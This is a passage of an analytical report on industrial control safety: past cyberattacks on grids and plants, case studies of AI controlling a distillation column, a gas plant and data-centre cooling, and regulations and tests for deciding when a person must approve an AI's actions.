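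SANS and E-ISAC suggest that the three companies were attractive targets because they were so automated that their control centres could open breakers at many substations remotely. An AI that ran the network would need the same remote control. SANS and E-ISAC recommend requiring confirmation of commands and limiting each workstation to part of the network, so that an intruder at one desk could black out only one area. They also expected intruders to respond by sending commands directly to the equipment. This happened a year later, in December 2016, when malware at a transmission substation near Kyiv sent commands to the breakers without using an operator's screen, and part of the city lost power for about an hour.

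An attack on an Israeli food producer in 2026 shows that manual controls meant for emergencies can also be used to cause damage. The plant's refrigeration used carbon dioxide, which has to reach the compressors as a gas. According to Help Net Security, an intruder switched two sets of valves to manual and held them open, and liquid carbon dioxide flooded the compressors and destroyed them. The intruder also locked the operators out by changing the central controller's login details. Engineers spent most of a week rebuilding the system because the replacement compressors did not match the originals. Profero, which handled the response, attributes the attack to a group directed by the Iranian state.

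Manual mode is useful to an attacker because it turns off the automatic correction. In the water tank example, an intruder who raised the setpoint would have to get past its limits, but one who switched the refill valve to manual could open it directly, because the setpoint would no longer control the valve. Many plants also let operators override some protections in manual mode, since operators are supposed to know what they are doing.

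Removing manual mode would take away what crews in Ukraine used to recover. A plant can instead keep some protections active in every mode. A simple circuit that stops a compressor when it detects liquid at the inlet would have worked whatever position the valves were in, provided the intruder could not reconfigure it. Plants can also keep manual control at the equipment, on a handwheel or a locked panel, rather than on a screen that someone can reach over a network. The Ukrainian crews had manual control at the substations, while the intruder at the Israeli plant evidently had it through the control system.

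An intruder who falsifies the display can also mislead operators into doing nothing during an upset or making a harmful correction to a process that is running normally. Since at least March 2026, a group that US agencies believe has links to Iran has connected to controllers at American water, energy and government sites, and the FBI found manipulated data on operator screens. After the Ukrainian attack, CISA advised preparing plans on the assumption that the control system is actively working against safe operation. Carrying out such plans requires operators who have gauges outside the network and are willing to believe them over the screen.

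### The Triton attack on a safety system

In 2017, intruders at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia installed malware, later named Triton, on the controllers of the plant's safety instrumented system (SIS), its last automatic layer of protection. With control of the SIS, they could have shut the plant down at will or stopped the SIS from acting during a real emergency.

A mistake in the attack exposed the intruders. On 4 August, some of the safety controllers detected a mismatch between their redundant processors and shut the plant down safely. Investigators called in afterwards found the malware. Julian Gutmanis, one of the responders, later said that an earlier shutdown in June had looked like an equipment fault, and that the plant had restarted after checks found nothing wrong. This gave the intruders about two more months before they were discovered.

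Staff had left the safety controllers' physical key switch in the "program" position instead of "run", and this lapse let the intruders load their code remotely. Having fewer operators on shift would not have corrected the switch position. The intrusion was caught because the controllers were designed to fail safely.

The case matters for the accident estimates because they all assume a working safety system. If an intruder silently disabled the SIS at the earlier plant, which has one upset a year from other causes, every upset under AI alone would become an accident, or about 1.05 a year. With an operator watching the AI and missing one upset in ten, the rate would be about 0.105 a year. Both rates are terrible, but the operator, as the only remaining safeguard, cuts the rate tenfold. This holds only if the operator's readings come from a source the intruder doesn't control.

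### What famous incidents leave out

These incidents show that crews can restore a grid by hand in an afternoon, and that a grid can collapse before anyone understands what is wrong. But the incidents can't show how often operators succeed, because successful interventions rarely lead to an investigation.

The earlier accident calculation illustrates the bias. A hundred plants that each had one upset a year from worn pumps, power cuts and similar causes would have 1,000 upsets in ten years. If operators miss one in ten and the safety system misses one in a hundred, the operators would stop about 900, the safety system would stop 99, and one would become an accident. Investigators would write about that accident, which by definition the operator failed to stop. Someone who read only accident reports might conclude that operators always fail, although they stopped nine upsets out of ten.

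In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, as the same kind of valve later did at Three Mile Island. Operators at both plants cut back the emergency cooling too early, but those at Davis-Besse found the open valve after about 20 minutes and closed a backup valve. The reactor was running at only 9% power and suffered no damage. Few people outside the industry have heard of the incident, and its lesson did not reach the operators at Three Mile Island in time.

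The same bias hides the successes of automation. Protection equipment disconnects faulty power lines all the time, but nobody writes a major report about it when it works correctly. Famous cases therefore make both people and machines look less reliable than they are, and there is no reason to expect the two distortions to cancel out.

Another problem with attack records is that plants may not recognise an attack. The Polish heat plant's operators first blamed a contractor, because maintenance was under way, and reported the event for information only. CERT Polska investigated because it knew about the other attacks that day (The Record). Without those attacks, the event would probably have been recorded as a contractor's error, just as Triton's first shutdown was mistaken for an equipment fault. Other events are wrongly recorded as attacks, and Oldsmar may be an example. Some incidents remain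 secret. *Need for continuous increased vigilance and heightened preparedness*, from Norway's offshore safety regulator Havtil, mentions a second Norwegian attack, similar to the one on the dam, that the authorities have not described publicly.

Waterfall Security Solutions, a security company, counted only 57 cyberattacks with physical effects worldwide in 2025 (TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes*). That is too few to compare plants that have operators with plants that don't, because the cases are divided among water works, grids, factories and different levels of staffing. Sites without staff may also be smaller and have weaker passwords, so a difference in their records would not show that the lack of operators caused it.

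Better evidence would have to come from day-to-day operation. The Iberian panel recommends checking every unexpected generator disconnection during normal operation, and CERT Polska wants companies to report unexplained failures as well as confirmed attacks. A plant could also go through its alarm logs and count the upsets that would have reached the safety system if an operator had not acted. If one plant's operators faced two such upsets a year and caught all 20 in a decade, their true miss rate could still be as high as 14%. Fifty similar plants that pooled their logs would have 100 cases in a year.

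## How have companies divided control between AI and people?

Some companies let AI adjust industrial equipment directly. Well-documented examples are a distillation column in Japan, a gas plant in Saudi Arabia and Google's data centres. In all three, the company let the AI make only a limited set of routine adjustments, kept its existing safety controls, and let people step in. Surveys and interviews suggest that many other sites still want a person to approve each change.

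### The distillation column at ENEOS Materials

ENEOS Materials chose a task for AI that its conventional controllers couldn't do. Yoshiro Sakura, a production technology manager there, told a Yokogawa conference in 2026 that the company didn't want to replace those controllers where they worked well. Control Global reports that the company looked for a process that still needed frequent action from operators, produced useful data, and mattered for stability, quality and energy use.

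The butadiene column suited AI control because its operators had to balance keeping the liquid level steady against using waste heat, and sudden rain or snow could upset that balance. According to Yokogawa (2022), experienced operators at many plants have to stop the automatic controls in such weather and enter the values themselves.

Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology developed the learning algorithm in 2018. Yokogawa tried it in 2019 on a training rig with three connected water tanks and in 2020 on a simulator of a whole chemical plant. The project at the column began in August 2020, when the plant still belonged to the chemical company JSR, which later sold its synthetic rubber business to ENEOS.

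The engineers built a simulator of the column, where the AI learned by trial and error instead of on the real plant. They then checked its decisions against past operating records, including periods when something went wrong. Next they ran it on live data and checked whether the process would have stayed stable, whether the product would have met its specification, and whether veteran operators were satisfied with its instructions. If the AI's behaviour was hard to explain or its energy benefit was unclear, they went back to training.

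For the next six months, operators reviewed the AI's recommendations and typed in the ones they accepted. Such a review is good at finding common mistakes but not rare ones. If the AI made a recommendation every 15 minutes, as often as operators had been adjusting the valves, they would have reviewed about 17,500 in that time. Even if none of those was harmful, the true rate of harmful recommendations could still be as high as one in 5,800, which would mean about six harmful adjustments a year under direct control. The published accounts don't include the number of recommendations operators rejected, which would show how much the review contributed.

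The AI first ran the column by itself from 17 January to 21 February 2022. In those 35 days, no operator had to take over and all the product met its specification. This showed that the AI could do the job, but it is very weak evidence that the AI was safer than the operators. If operators' slips upset the column about once every two years, as assumed earlier, operators would also get through 35 days without an upset 95% of the time.

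After a planned maintenance shutdown, the test continued for most of a year. According to Yokogawa (2023), the AI handled outside temperatures that varied by about 40°C and used 40% less steam than operators had needed to maintain the liquid level. ENEOS could still use the same model after modifying the plant during the shutdown, which is encouraging because changes to a plant can make a trained model unreliable. The company formally adopted the system in March 2023. By 2026 the system had run for more than four years, and Sakura reported no problems with the model.

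ENEOS relied on safeguards outside the AI to keep the plant safe. Fixed rules limit what the AI can do, and the control system's alarms and interlocks, which block an action unless certain conditions hold, stayed in place. The companies also planned how to respond if the AI malfunctioned. JSR was responsible for evaluating the system's safety, so the supplier was not the only one assessing its own product. Sakura said that "the AI model was never the only safety barrier".

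Operators can also switch the AI off, but they would then presumably have to adjust the two valves by hand again, because no conventional controller could manage them. The AI gives operators no chance to practise this skill. ENEOS's production technology director, Masataka Masutani, mentioned the retirement of experienced staff as one of the industry's difficulties, so the operators who could judge the AI's recommendations in 2021 may have left by the time it fails.

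All of these figures come from Yokogawa and its customer. Yokogawa sponsored the 2026 article, and a Japanese government programme for industrial safety subsidised the original project. Yokogawa says that removing manual inputs helped to prevent human error and improved safety. It is plausible that this prevented slips, but Yokogawa's announcement doesn't compare the number of errors or upsets before and after.

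### Gas treatment at Fadhili

At Aramco's Fadhili plant, several controllers built with the same algorithm work together on a larger operation, acid gas removal. A liquid called an amine absorbs gases such as hydrogen sulphide from natural gas. Steam then heats the amine to drive those gases off, so that the plant can reuse the liquid.

Yokogawa trained the controllers on a simulator and evaluated their reliability before connecting them to the plant's control system. According to Control Global's *Aramco and Yokogawa commission autonomous-control, AI agents*, Yokogawa introduced them in three phases until they controlled the core of the process. In the first results, the plant used 10–15% less amine and steam and about 5% less power, the process was steadier, and operators intervened less. The companies announced these results in October 2025, while a detailed evaluation was still under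 way.

Fadhili is a harder test than the ENEOS column because one controller's changes can disturb the part of the process that another controls. Introducing the controllers in phases makes it easier to tell which one caused a problem. Control Global doesn't mention a period in which operators entered recommendations by hand. By then Yokogawa had more than three years of experience at ENEOS, but that is better evidence for its method of building controllers than for any particular controller. Each new policy learns a different plant, so a good record on a butadiene column doesn't show that a policy for gas treatment is free of mistakes.

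### Google's data centres

Google used AI to advise on data centre cooling in 2016 and had given it direct control by 2018. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the newer system. Every five minutes, it collects readings from thousands of sensors, predicts how different combinations of actions would affect energy use, and chooses the one expected to use the least energy within the safety limits. That allows up to 288 decisions a day, which would be a lot of work for people to carry out by hand.

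The system estimates its confidence in each possible action and discards those with low confidence. The operators set limits, and the AI checks its choice against them in the cloud. The local control system checks the choice again before acting. This local check also helps security, because an attacker who took over the cloud service would still have to get a harmful command past it.

Operators at Google's data centers can leave AI control at any time, and conventional rules then take over the cooling. Unlike the fallback at ENEOS, this one doesn't require anyone to adjust equipment by hand, so it should work even if the operators are out of practice. The system has a human on the loop, because a person manages it and can intervene if it seems to be taking too much risk, as MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) reports.

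Google restricted the AI to a narrow range of operating conditions, accepting smaller energy savings as a result. When direct control began, the energy needed for each unit of cooling was 12% below its historical level, and about nine months later it was around 30% below. Dan Fuenffinger, an operator, told Gamble and Gao that the AI had learned to use winter weather to produce colder water, which reduced the energy needed for cooling.

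It isn't clear how much of the saving came from the AI, because a comparison with past performance also includes any other improvements Google made in the meantime. Evans and Gao (2016) had announced the advisory system, and its reported 40% saving became the industry's best-known figure. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that other researchers criticised that claim for its lack of peer review and reproducibility. It contrasts the claim with a better-documented experiment at Google's data centres that cut costs by 17.9% using model predictive control, in which software plans several steps ahead with a model of the process and revises the plan as new readings arrive.

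Experiments that compare AI with the existing controls during the same period give more reliable figures. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes two such trials, in which AI saved 9% of cooling energy on a university campus and 13% in a mixed-use building with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. Uptime Intelligence's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that published savings may be a poor guide to what operators would save at their own sites.

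The survey also does not classify Google's system as reinforcement learning, because no public primary source confirms MIT Technology Review's description of it as such. Gamble and Gao describe a method that predicts the results of possible actions and chooses the best, which looks closer to predictive control. Google's experience is therefore better evidence about how to introduce AI control than about the reliability of a controller like the one at ENEOS.

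The Star's *Can AI clean up one of the dirtiest corners* (2022) reported in July 2022 that Google's system was still adjusting the data centres. This appears to be the latest dated public confirmation that the system was running. The highlights of Google's *2026 Environmental Report* (2026) list clean energy contracts and water projects but not AI control of cooling. Google may have replaced the system, or may now consider it too ordinary to advertise.

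Former Google engineers now sell a similar approach through their company Phaidra. One customer is CoreWeave, which runs data centres for AI. Conventional controllers there react only after the coolant warms up, which takes three to five minutes. Phaidra (2026) says its controller reads the servers' power use and changes the coolant's setpoint within ten seconds, before most of the heat arrives. In live trials, it reduced temperature overshoots by 75–80% compared with well-tuned conventional controllers. These are the supplier's own figures, but they show why a company might drop human approval, since an operator who took a minute to approve each change would remove much of the benefit.

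### Sites that still require approval

Advania, an IT services company, surveyed Finland's industrial network market in 2026 and found that AI had very little freedom to act by itself. Timo Lindfors, who runs its network business, told the electronics magazine ETN that he knew of no industrial site in Finland where AI changes the network without a person's approval. The survey covered the networks that connect industrial equipment, not the control of valves or setpoints. ETN doesn't report the number of respondents, and Advania sells network services.

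Lindfors was cautious mainly because a bad change could stop production or endanger people. Before a site accepts an AI's proposal, its staff want to know what the AI would change, why, and what the risks are. They then make the change themselves or let the AI do it. At many critical sites, a second specialist has to check even the changes that people propose, so an AI that acted without approval would have more freedom there than the site's own experts.

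Lindfors also thinks an AI should have to present a plan for undoing a change before making it. This works better for networks than for physical processes. An engineer can restore a firewall's old settings in minutes, but can't put back water that has spilled from a tank or reverse a reaction that has overheated. Plants that let AI adjust a process need limits that prevent harm as well as a way to undo commands.

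He expects companies to start with tasks whose effects they can contain, and to loosen the limits as the AI proves reliable. Later, an AI might simulate its changes before making them, and a second AI might detect a bad result and reverse it. According to Advania, no Finnish site has reached that stage.

Surveys of utilities and other essential services tend to cover AI use in general, so they don't show how many let it control equipment. Traficom, Finland's transport and communications agency, surveyed 54 organisations critical to the country's security of supply. Traficom's *Liite* (2026), an annex with the detailed results, reports that 90% used AI. Of those, 92% used it for non-critical tasks and 29%, or about 14 organisations, for tasks critical to their core business. Such a task could be scheduling repairs or running a pump. Some 47% planned to introduce AI for critical tasks, and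 this group may overlap with those that already used it that way.

Many of these organisations may not be ready for that. According to Traficom's *Tekoälyn käyttö kriittisillä sektoreilla* (2026), a summary of the same survey, only 41% had worked out how an attacker might threaten their AI systems, and 28% thought they knew enough about AI security. Traficom calls the results indicative, which is reasonable with 54 respondents.

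Utilities elsewhere also seem to be at an early stage. Cisco's *2026 State of Industrial AI Report* (2026), based on a survey of more than 175 decision-makers at utilities in 19 countries, discusses what these companies would need to move from "targeted deployments" to wider use, which would require networks of the kind Cisco sells.

Security teams have also been slow to let AI agents act. Takepoint Research surveyed companies about AI in industrial cybersecurity in a 2026 study sponsored by two security companies. Nozomi Networks' *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment* (2026) reports that 5% of respondents had AI agents in production and 16.2% were running pilots. Only 11.9% had formally reviewed which AI decisions could directly affect physical processes, safety systems or continuity of operations. Without that review, a company can't sensibly decide which decisions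 need a person's approval.

### Releasing the human step by step

Interviews can explain these choices better than percentages can. Bosch, Kazman and colleagues interviewed 18 senior practitioners in March and April 2026 for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), and found many of them through their own professional networks. The study is about generative AI in software, not process control, and only two participants worked in or for the energy sector.

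One of them, a consultant who had worked on autonomous underwater vehicles for energy companies, wanted a human in the loop at the start of any project. The consultant would then stop requiring approval for some tasks as confidence grew, so that "we can see how we can incrementally release the human".

The consultant's customers imagined an operator who presses one button to wake the vehicle and another to send it on a mission. To build this, the engineers would have to divide the task into perhaps 250 parts and take each one seriously. Engineers once gave a vehicle more autonomy without first repeating the controlled tests. The $5 million vehicle went off course after the third obstacle, and its emergency stop ended the run. The mistake did little harm because it happened in a controlled environment. The consultant blamed the skipped tests, not autonomy itself.

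The other participant from the sector, who designs systems for a renewable energy provider, advised colleagues not to mention that a system uses AI, but to "box it in and prove it". ENEOS's limits and interlocks also confine the AI.

Proving that an AI system is reliable enough is difficult when the target is strict. A participant who works on driver assistance systems for cars had a target of 0.00000001 failures an hour and thought the industry lacked the methods to show that AI meets it. Demonstrating that rate with 95% confidence through road testing alone would take about 34,000 years without a failure. Even the lowest rate that the IEC lets designers assume for an ordinary control system, 0.00001 dangerous failures an hour, would take 34 years without a dangerous failure to demonstrate on one column, compared with ENEOS's four years.

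Almost everyone in the study treated a human in the loop as the current default, and many expected to move to a human on the loop. Some organisations had reasons besides performance for keeping human approval. One bank's policy required it for all AI systems. A participant in defence surveillance said that national law required human responsibility for lethal decisions, and expected this to change quickly in a war. Energy companies may face similar pressure to relax human approval during an emergency, when approval takes the most time and a mistake does the most damage.

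### What companies handed over and what they kept

The plants with direct AI control resemble each other more than they do the Finnish networks. Evonik's butene column, where operators still decide whether to use the AI's settings, falls between the two groups.

| Case | What the AI adjusts | Evidence before direct control | What stays outside the AI | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENEOS column | Two valves | Simulator, past records, live data, six months of recommendations | Output limits, alarms, interlocks, off-switch | 40% less steam to hold the level |
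| Fadhili gas plant | Acid gas removal | Simulator, reliability checks, introduction in three phases | Existing safety functions, operators who can intervene | 10–15% less steam and amine |
| Google data centres | Cooling equipment | A period of AI advice | Operators' limits, local check, conventional rules, override | About 30% less energy per unit of cooling |
| Evonik column | Nothing directly | Not applicable yet | Every setting | About 6% less steam per unit of product |

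Companies gave AI control of small, frequent adjustments with a measurable goal. If the AI opens a valve slightly too far, the error soon shows up in the fluid level, and the next adjustment can correct it. Firewall changes are less frequent and can affect many machines at once, and a mistake may go unnoticed until somebody needs the blocked connection. It is therefore reasonable to trust AI with the valve sooner than with the firewall, even though the valve is closer to the physical danger.

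None of these accounts describes an AI that starts up a plant from cold or manages online maintenance. People still do that work, and Bridges and Clark estimate that most major accidents happen during it.

The companies mostly demanded evidence that the AI worked well in ordinary conditions. Simulators, past records and operators' reviews can show that it holds the level, saves energy and usually makes sensible decisions, but they can't rule out rare, serious mistakes, as the calculation for the six-month review illustrates. To deal with those, the companies kept safeguards that don't depend on the AI. This division is sound as long as the safeguards work and an attacker can't disable them at the same time.

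Some companies dropped human approval for reasons other than safety. Google's operators wanted the AI to control the system directly because carrying out its advice was too much work. ENEOS wanted to save steam and relieve operators of a repetitive task. Operators who find approvals tedious may also approve them carelessly, so removing this step may reduce safety less than it seems, though neither company has shown this by experiment.

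Published cases probably give too favourable a picture. Suppliers announce successful projects, but a plant that tried an AI controller and switched it off has little reason to report it. ENEOS also looked for a process that suited AI. A company that used AI on a process with poor sensors or no clear goal might get much worse results.

### No accident rates before and after

None of these cases includes accident rates from before and after the AI took over. Most include figures on energy use, product quality or the number of manual interventions, none of which measures safety directly. A drop in interventions could mean the process is steadier, or that operators have stopped noticing when they should act. Saving energy by running the process closer to a limit can even reduce safety, although nothing suggests this happened at ENEOS or Fadhili.

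Companies couldn't learn much from accident counts anyway, because accidents are rare. In the earlier calculation with one upset from other causes every five years, there were 0.0052 accidents a year under operator control, compared with 0.00025 when an AI ran the plant and an operator watched. Ten plants that each ran for ten years would probably have no accidents under either arrangement. But their safety systems would act about 52 times under operator control and two or three times with the watched AI. Most control systems could record these events, and companies could detect the difference long before anyone was hurt.

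The two building trials come closest to this kind of comparison. In both, the AI kept to the buildings' comfort limits about as often as the existing controls and used less energy. A plant could run a similar trial by switching between AI and manual control each week and counting alarms, upsets and safety-system activations. At a column like ENEOS's, where a mistake usually does little harm, the manual weeks would also give operators the practice they need to take over when the AI fails.

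## Which decisions still need a person?

The decisions that still need a person's approval are mostly those that are hard to undo and leave time to think, such as restarting a plant or bypassing a safety function. None of the main official rules on AI in industrial plants requires a person to approve every action. Regulators and standards bodies want people to set limits, keep watch and be able to take over, with automatic protection where a process moves too fast for a person to respond.

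### What CISA and its partners advise

In their December 2025 guidance, CISA, ASD's ACSC and seven other agencies cite safety and latency as reasons to limit AI's active control of operational technology (OT) without a human in the loop. Latency is an odd reason to involve a person, because waiting for approval delays the response further. An AI system in the cloud may respond too late for a fast process, but that is a reason to keep AI out of fast control loops whether or not a person is involved.

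The agencies also warn that when AI controls equipment directly, a problem can escalate before operators notice. They therefore recommend requiring a person to step in at certain points. The trigger could be a safety threshold, a reading from a different sensor or a change in the plant's state. At the water tank, the AI might choose its own setpoints between 2.5 and 3.3 metres but need an operator's approval outside that range, or whenever a float gauge and the electronic sensor differ by more than 10 cm.

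The agencies are firmer about language models, which they say "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions for OT because they can produce plausible but false information. They don't define a safety decision, and Alhazmi's experiment is a borderline case. The language model there had no control over the shutdown system, but its choices during upsets decided whether the simulated plant shut down. It kept the plant running in the main trial, but with less time to reason it made the kind of confident mistake the agencies warn about. Keeping language models out of the safety instrumented system (SIS) is easy to justify, but banning them from every decision that affects an upset would also rule out their most promising use.

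The guidance includes three requirements for when the AI fails. Owners should:

- have a mechanism that returns the process to conventional automation or manual operation
- set thresholds for leaving AI control, for example when its outputs fall below a safety or performance standard
- add the AI's failures to their safety procedures, including how to bypass or replace it

The tank can easily meet the first requirement because the three-term formula can take over. The fallback at the ENEOS column is apparently manual, so it is only as good as the operators' practice.

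The agencies expect human oversight to keep operators trained as well as catch errors, but operators probably retain less skill by approving an AI's actions than by carrying them out themselves. The guidance is also voluntary.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act is binding, but its duties for high-risk systems have not taken effect yet. Article 14 requires suppliers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. In the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, ignore or reverse that output, and stop the system in a safe state. The supplier must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice.

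Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight to match a system's risks, autonomy and setting. It requires confirmation before action only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where two people must normally confirm a match. It has no such rule for operating valves or breakers, and Sharma and Pursiainen point out that the Act does not prohibit fully automated operation.

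Many AI controllers will probably fall outside Article 14. According to the Austrian regulator RTR, the high-risk class for infrastructure covers safety components in digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Chemical plants are not on the list, although separate EU rules on products such as pressure equipment may bring in some of their AI. The law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* reports that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, a government must also have designated the operator a "critical entity". The same system could therefore be high-risk at a large water utility but not at a small one.

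In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the definition of a safety component and the starting dates for the duties. The duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for infrastructure and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A system already in service by the starting date is exempt until its design changes significantly. If public authorities are meant to use such a system, however, it must comply by 2 August 2030. Machinery now falls under its own regulation, and the Commission must add AI requirements to it by August 2028.

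An AI system is now a safety component if its purpose is to prevent or reduce danger to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Software that only optimises or automates something does not count unless its failure would be dangerous. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), from the law firm DLA Piper, contrasts AI that saves energy, whose failure might only waste energy, with AI that detects overheating and shuts equipment down.

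Whether the Act classes an AI controller as high-risk therefore depends on the other safeguards. If the tank's independent shut-off still works, a bad setpoint wastes water but floods nothing, so the controller is probably not high-risk. It probably would be if the owner removed the shut-off and relied on the AI. This gives companies a good reason to keep separate safety systems, but it also means the Act won't require human oversight of many AI controllers that run plants.

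The European Commission's examples of high-risk and exempt AI are hard to apply to power grids. Its *Critical Infrastructure* page lists AI that detects anomalies in grid data as high-risk if it supports decisions on load distribution, stability or shutdown, but lists almost the same AI as exempt if a human operator checks the anomalies. The Commission also exempts an AI that forecasts imbalances every 15 minutes because its link to harm is indirect, while accepting that a wrong forecast could affect grid stability. Indirect effects can matter a great deal, as the operators' reasonable decisions before the Iberian blackout showed.

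Even where Article 14 applies, inspectors will find it hard to enforce. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) concludes that there is no clear standard for when oversight is "effective", or when an overseer understands a system well enough. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's focus on suppliers leaves the design and working conditions that cause automation bias inadequately covered. A supplier could meet the wording of the article by warning operators about overtrust, but many of the AutoCAMS students followed wrong advice despite such a warning.

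### Functional-safety standards

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on equipment, such as an automatic shut-off, working correctly when needed. The main standard for it in the process industry, IEC 61511, has no special rules for AI, but its ordinary rules make it hard to use a trained model in a safety function. Designers have to show how reliable each function is, test it regularly, and keep the safety system independent enough from the ordinary controls. IEC 61508, the more general standard behind IEC 61511, recommends against using AI to correct faults in functions rated safety integrity level (SIL) 2 or higher.

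Under IEC 61511, the safety instrumented system (SIS) shuts a process down without human approval, but the process normally stays down until someone resets it. People may also bypass a safety function, but only under a procedure and with other measures to make up for the lost protection.

Sharma and Pursiainen summarise two newer documents that deal with AI directly. ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) covers ways to keep a system safe when part of it uses AI, including surrounding AI-controlled equipment with safety functions that contain no AI. ENEOS and Aramco already do something similar. ISO/IEC TS 8200 (2024) covers controllability, meaning whether people can observe what the system is doing and take control from it, how the system reacts to uncertainty, and how engineers can verify all this. Sharma and Pursiainen conclude from these documents that more autonomy is acceptable only if people can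 monitor the system, interrupt it and take over in time.

The first of these documents is a technical report that gives guidance but sets no requirements. CISA and ASD's ACSC add that current international AI standards mostly suit office IT, and that AI systems may not meet the strict safety standards of critical infrastructure.

### The nuclear industry's 30-minute rule

Nuclear regulators have spent decades on the similar problem of when a plant's designers may count on an operator to act. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation says in *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024) that if a fault could need a response within about 30 minutes, the safety system should start automatically and work without human action.

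The period is a design principle, not a figure derived from measurements of how fast operators think. ONR explains that mistakes are most likely just after a fault, when operators are under stress and face many alarms before they understand the situation. The period starts at the first indication to the operator that the plant needs protection. European regulators start it slightly earlier, at the fault itself. The International Atomic Energy Agency suggests 30 minutes for actions in the control room and 60 for actions elsewhere in the plant.

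During the 30 minutes, operators may still start a safety system before it starts automatically, or try to repair one that has failed, but they should not be able to switch off one that is correctly responding to a fault. A design that followed this principle would have stopped the operators at Three Mile Island from cutting back the emergency cooling.

ONR allows shorter times for simple cases. A crane driver who sees a load swing is already in control, has few possible faults to consider, and always responds by stopping. An operator facing an unexplained rise in pressure has none of these advantages.

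The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also considered requiring more automation, but closed the issue in 2000 without new requirements because plants had improved their training, simulators and emergency procedures since its 1982 analysis. In that analysis, recorded in *Item B-17*, the NRC assumed that automatic controls fail about once in 10,000 demands, while trained operators fail about once in 100 during the first, stressful phase of an emergency and once in 1,000 later. On those figures, automation was 100 times more reliable early on and 10 times more reliable later. But the NRC warned that a more detailed analysis could change its comparison of costs and benefits by a factor of 10 to 100 in either direction.

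The American Nuclear Society also has a standard for actions that operators must complete within a time limit, *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2024). According to an older description on GlobalSpec, a catalogue of standards, its times are the minimums a plant's design must provide before anyone may count on an operator to act, not targets for how fast operators should work.

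### Approval can be too slow to help

A plant that relies on approval to stop a bad AI action depends on an operator in the same way. One pump failure in the simulated acetone plant left about seven minutes to respond. If an AI proposed starting the standby pump and the operator took ten minutes to check the proposal, the approval would add no protection because the plant would stop first. It would also add none if the operator approved within ten seconds to save the plant, because nobody would have checked the proposal.

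ONR's method compares the time a person needs with the time the process allows. Suppose the tank's refill valve has stuck wide open and the water is rising 2 cm a minute. A second valve takes four minutes to close, during which the water rises up to 8 cm more, so closing must begin by 3.92 metres to keep the water below 4. If a person needs thirty minutes to notice and diagnose the fault and two more to send the command, the water rises 64 cm before closing begins. The alarm must therefore sound at 3.28 metres or lower.

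If the operator had to spend 15 minutes walking to a hand valve that closes equally fast, the alarm would have to sound at 3.02 metres, only 2 cm above the normal level, and would ring constantly. The plant would then need an automatic shut-off, a slower refill pipe or a taller tank, because more careful supervision wouldn't give the operator enough time. ONR describes a common compromise with two alarms. A "High" alarm warns of an undesirable trend, which the operator may correct. If the reading reaches "High High", a safety system acts automatically and shows the operator what it has done.

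Approving decisions in advance can solve part of the time problem. A person can't approve each breaker that opens during a grid collapse, but people can decide months earlier which districts to disconnect first and at what grid frequency. They then have time to debate the plan, test it in simulation and change it. The same applies to an AI controller's limits. An engineer who approves a range of 2 to 3.5 metres has in effect approved thousands of setpoints, and has more time to consider them than an operator on shift would.

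### Four tests for a decision

Where a person does have time, approval is still worthwhile only if it prevents more harm than it causes. A short formula makes the trade-off clearer. Let:

- *p* be the share of the AI's proposals that are harmful
- *c* be the share of harmful proposals that the person catches
- *H* be the cost of carrying out a harmful proposal
- *d* be the average cost of asking, including delay and good proposals that the person wrongly refuses

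Approval pays for itself when *p* × *c* × *H* is greater than *d*, where *p* is the chance that a proposal is harmful, *c* is the chance that the person catches a harmful proposal, *H* is the cost of the harm, and *d* is the cost of the delay. Suppose one proposal in a thousand is harmful and the person catches 57% of those, as the AutoCAMS students did. Then *H* must be more than about 1,750 times *d*. If delaying a valve adjustment wastes $1 of steam, approval makes sense only if a harmful adjustment costs more than about $1,750.

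The first thing to consider is how much time is available for the decision, which affects *d*. With hours to spare, a ten-minute check does almost no harm. If the process gets out of control in less time than a person needs to decide, the harm from asking a person includes the accident.

*H* is low for small valve adjustments, which are easy to reverse, and much higher when nobody can undo a mistake or even see it. For example, a disabled alarm can go unnoticed because it causes no trouble until the plant needs it.

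Unfamiliar conditions raise *p*. Sharma and Pursiainen warn that an automated system may fail to act, repeat earlier responses or behave erratically in conditions its rules don't cover. If one proposal in twenty is harmful in such conditions, human approval is worthwhile once *H* is about 35 times *d*. But people also make far more errors in unfamiliar tasks, so *c* may fall as *p* rises. If the plant can shut down safely, doing so may be better than relying on the AI or a rushed operator.

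An AI may not recognise that a situation is new to it, so the trigger for calling a person should be outside the AI. The trigger could be a reading beyond the range of the training data, a disagreement between two sensors, or a second failed attempt to correct the same fault.

The last test is whether the person knows anything the AI doesn't, which affects *c*. An operator who has looked into the tank, or knows that a maintenance crew is still working on the pipe, can catch an error that the AI couldn't find with any amount of computing.

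The factors also interact, since adding approvals for trivial changes can cause approval fatigue and lower *c* for the important ones. The 57% figure comes from students in a laboratory, and *p* is unknown at most plants, so the formula is better for comparing tasks than for calculating savings.

### Which tasks pass the tests

The table applies these tests to nine common tasks. It assumes a plant with an independent SIS and fixed limits on the AI's commands.

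| Task | Time to decide | If the decision is wrong | What a person may know | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trimming a valve or setpoint within limits | Minutes | The next adjustment usually corrects it | Little | AI, with a person on the loop |
| Starting a standby pump | Often minutes | Usually easy to reverse | Whether the pump is under repair | AI or a simple rule, unless maintenance has locked the pump out |
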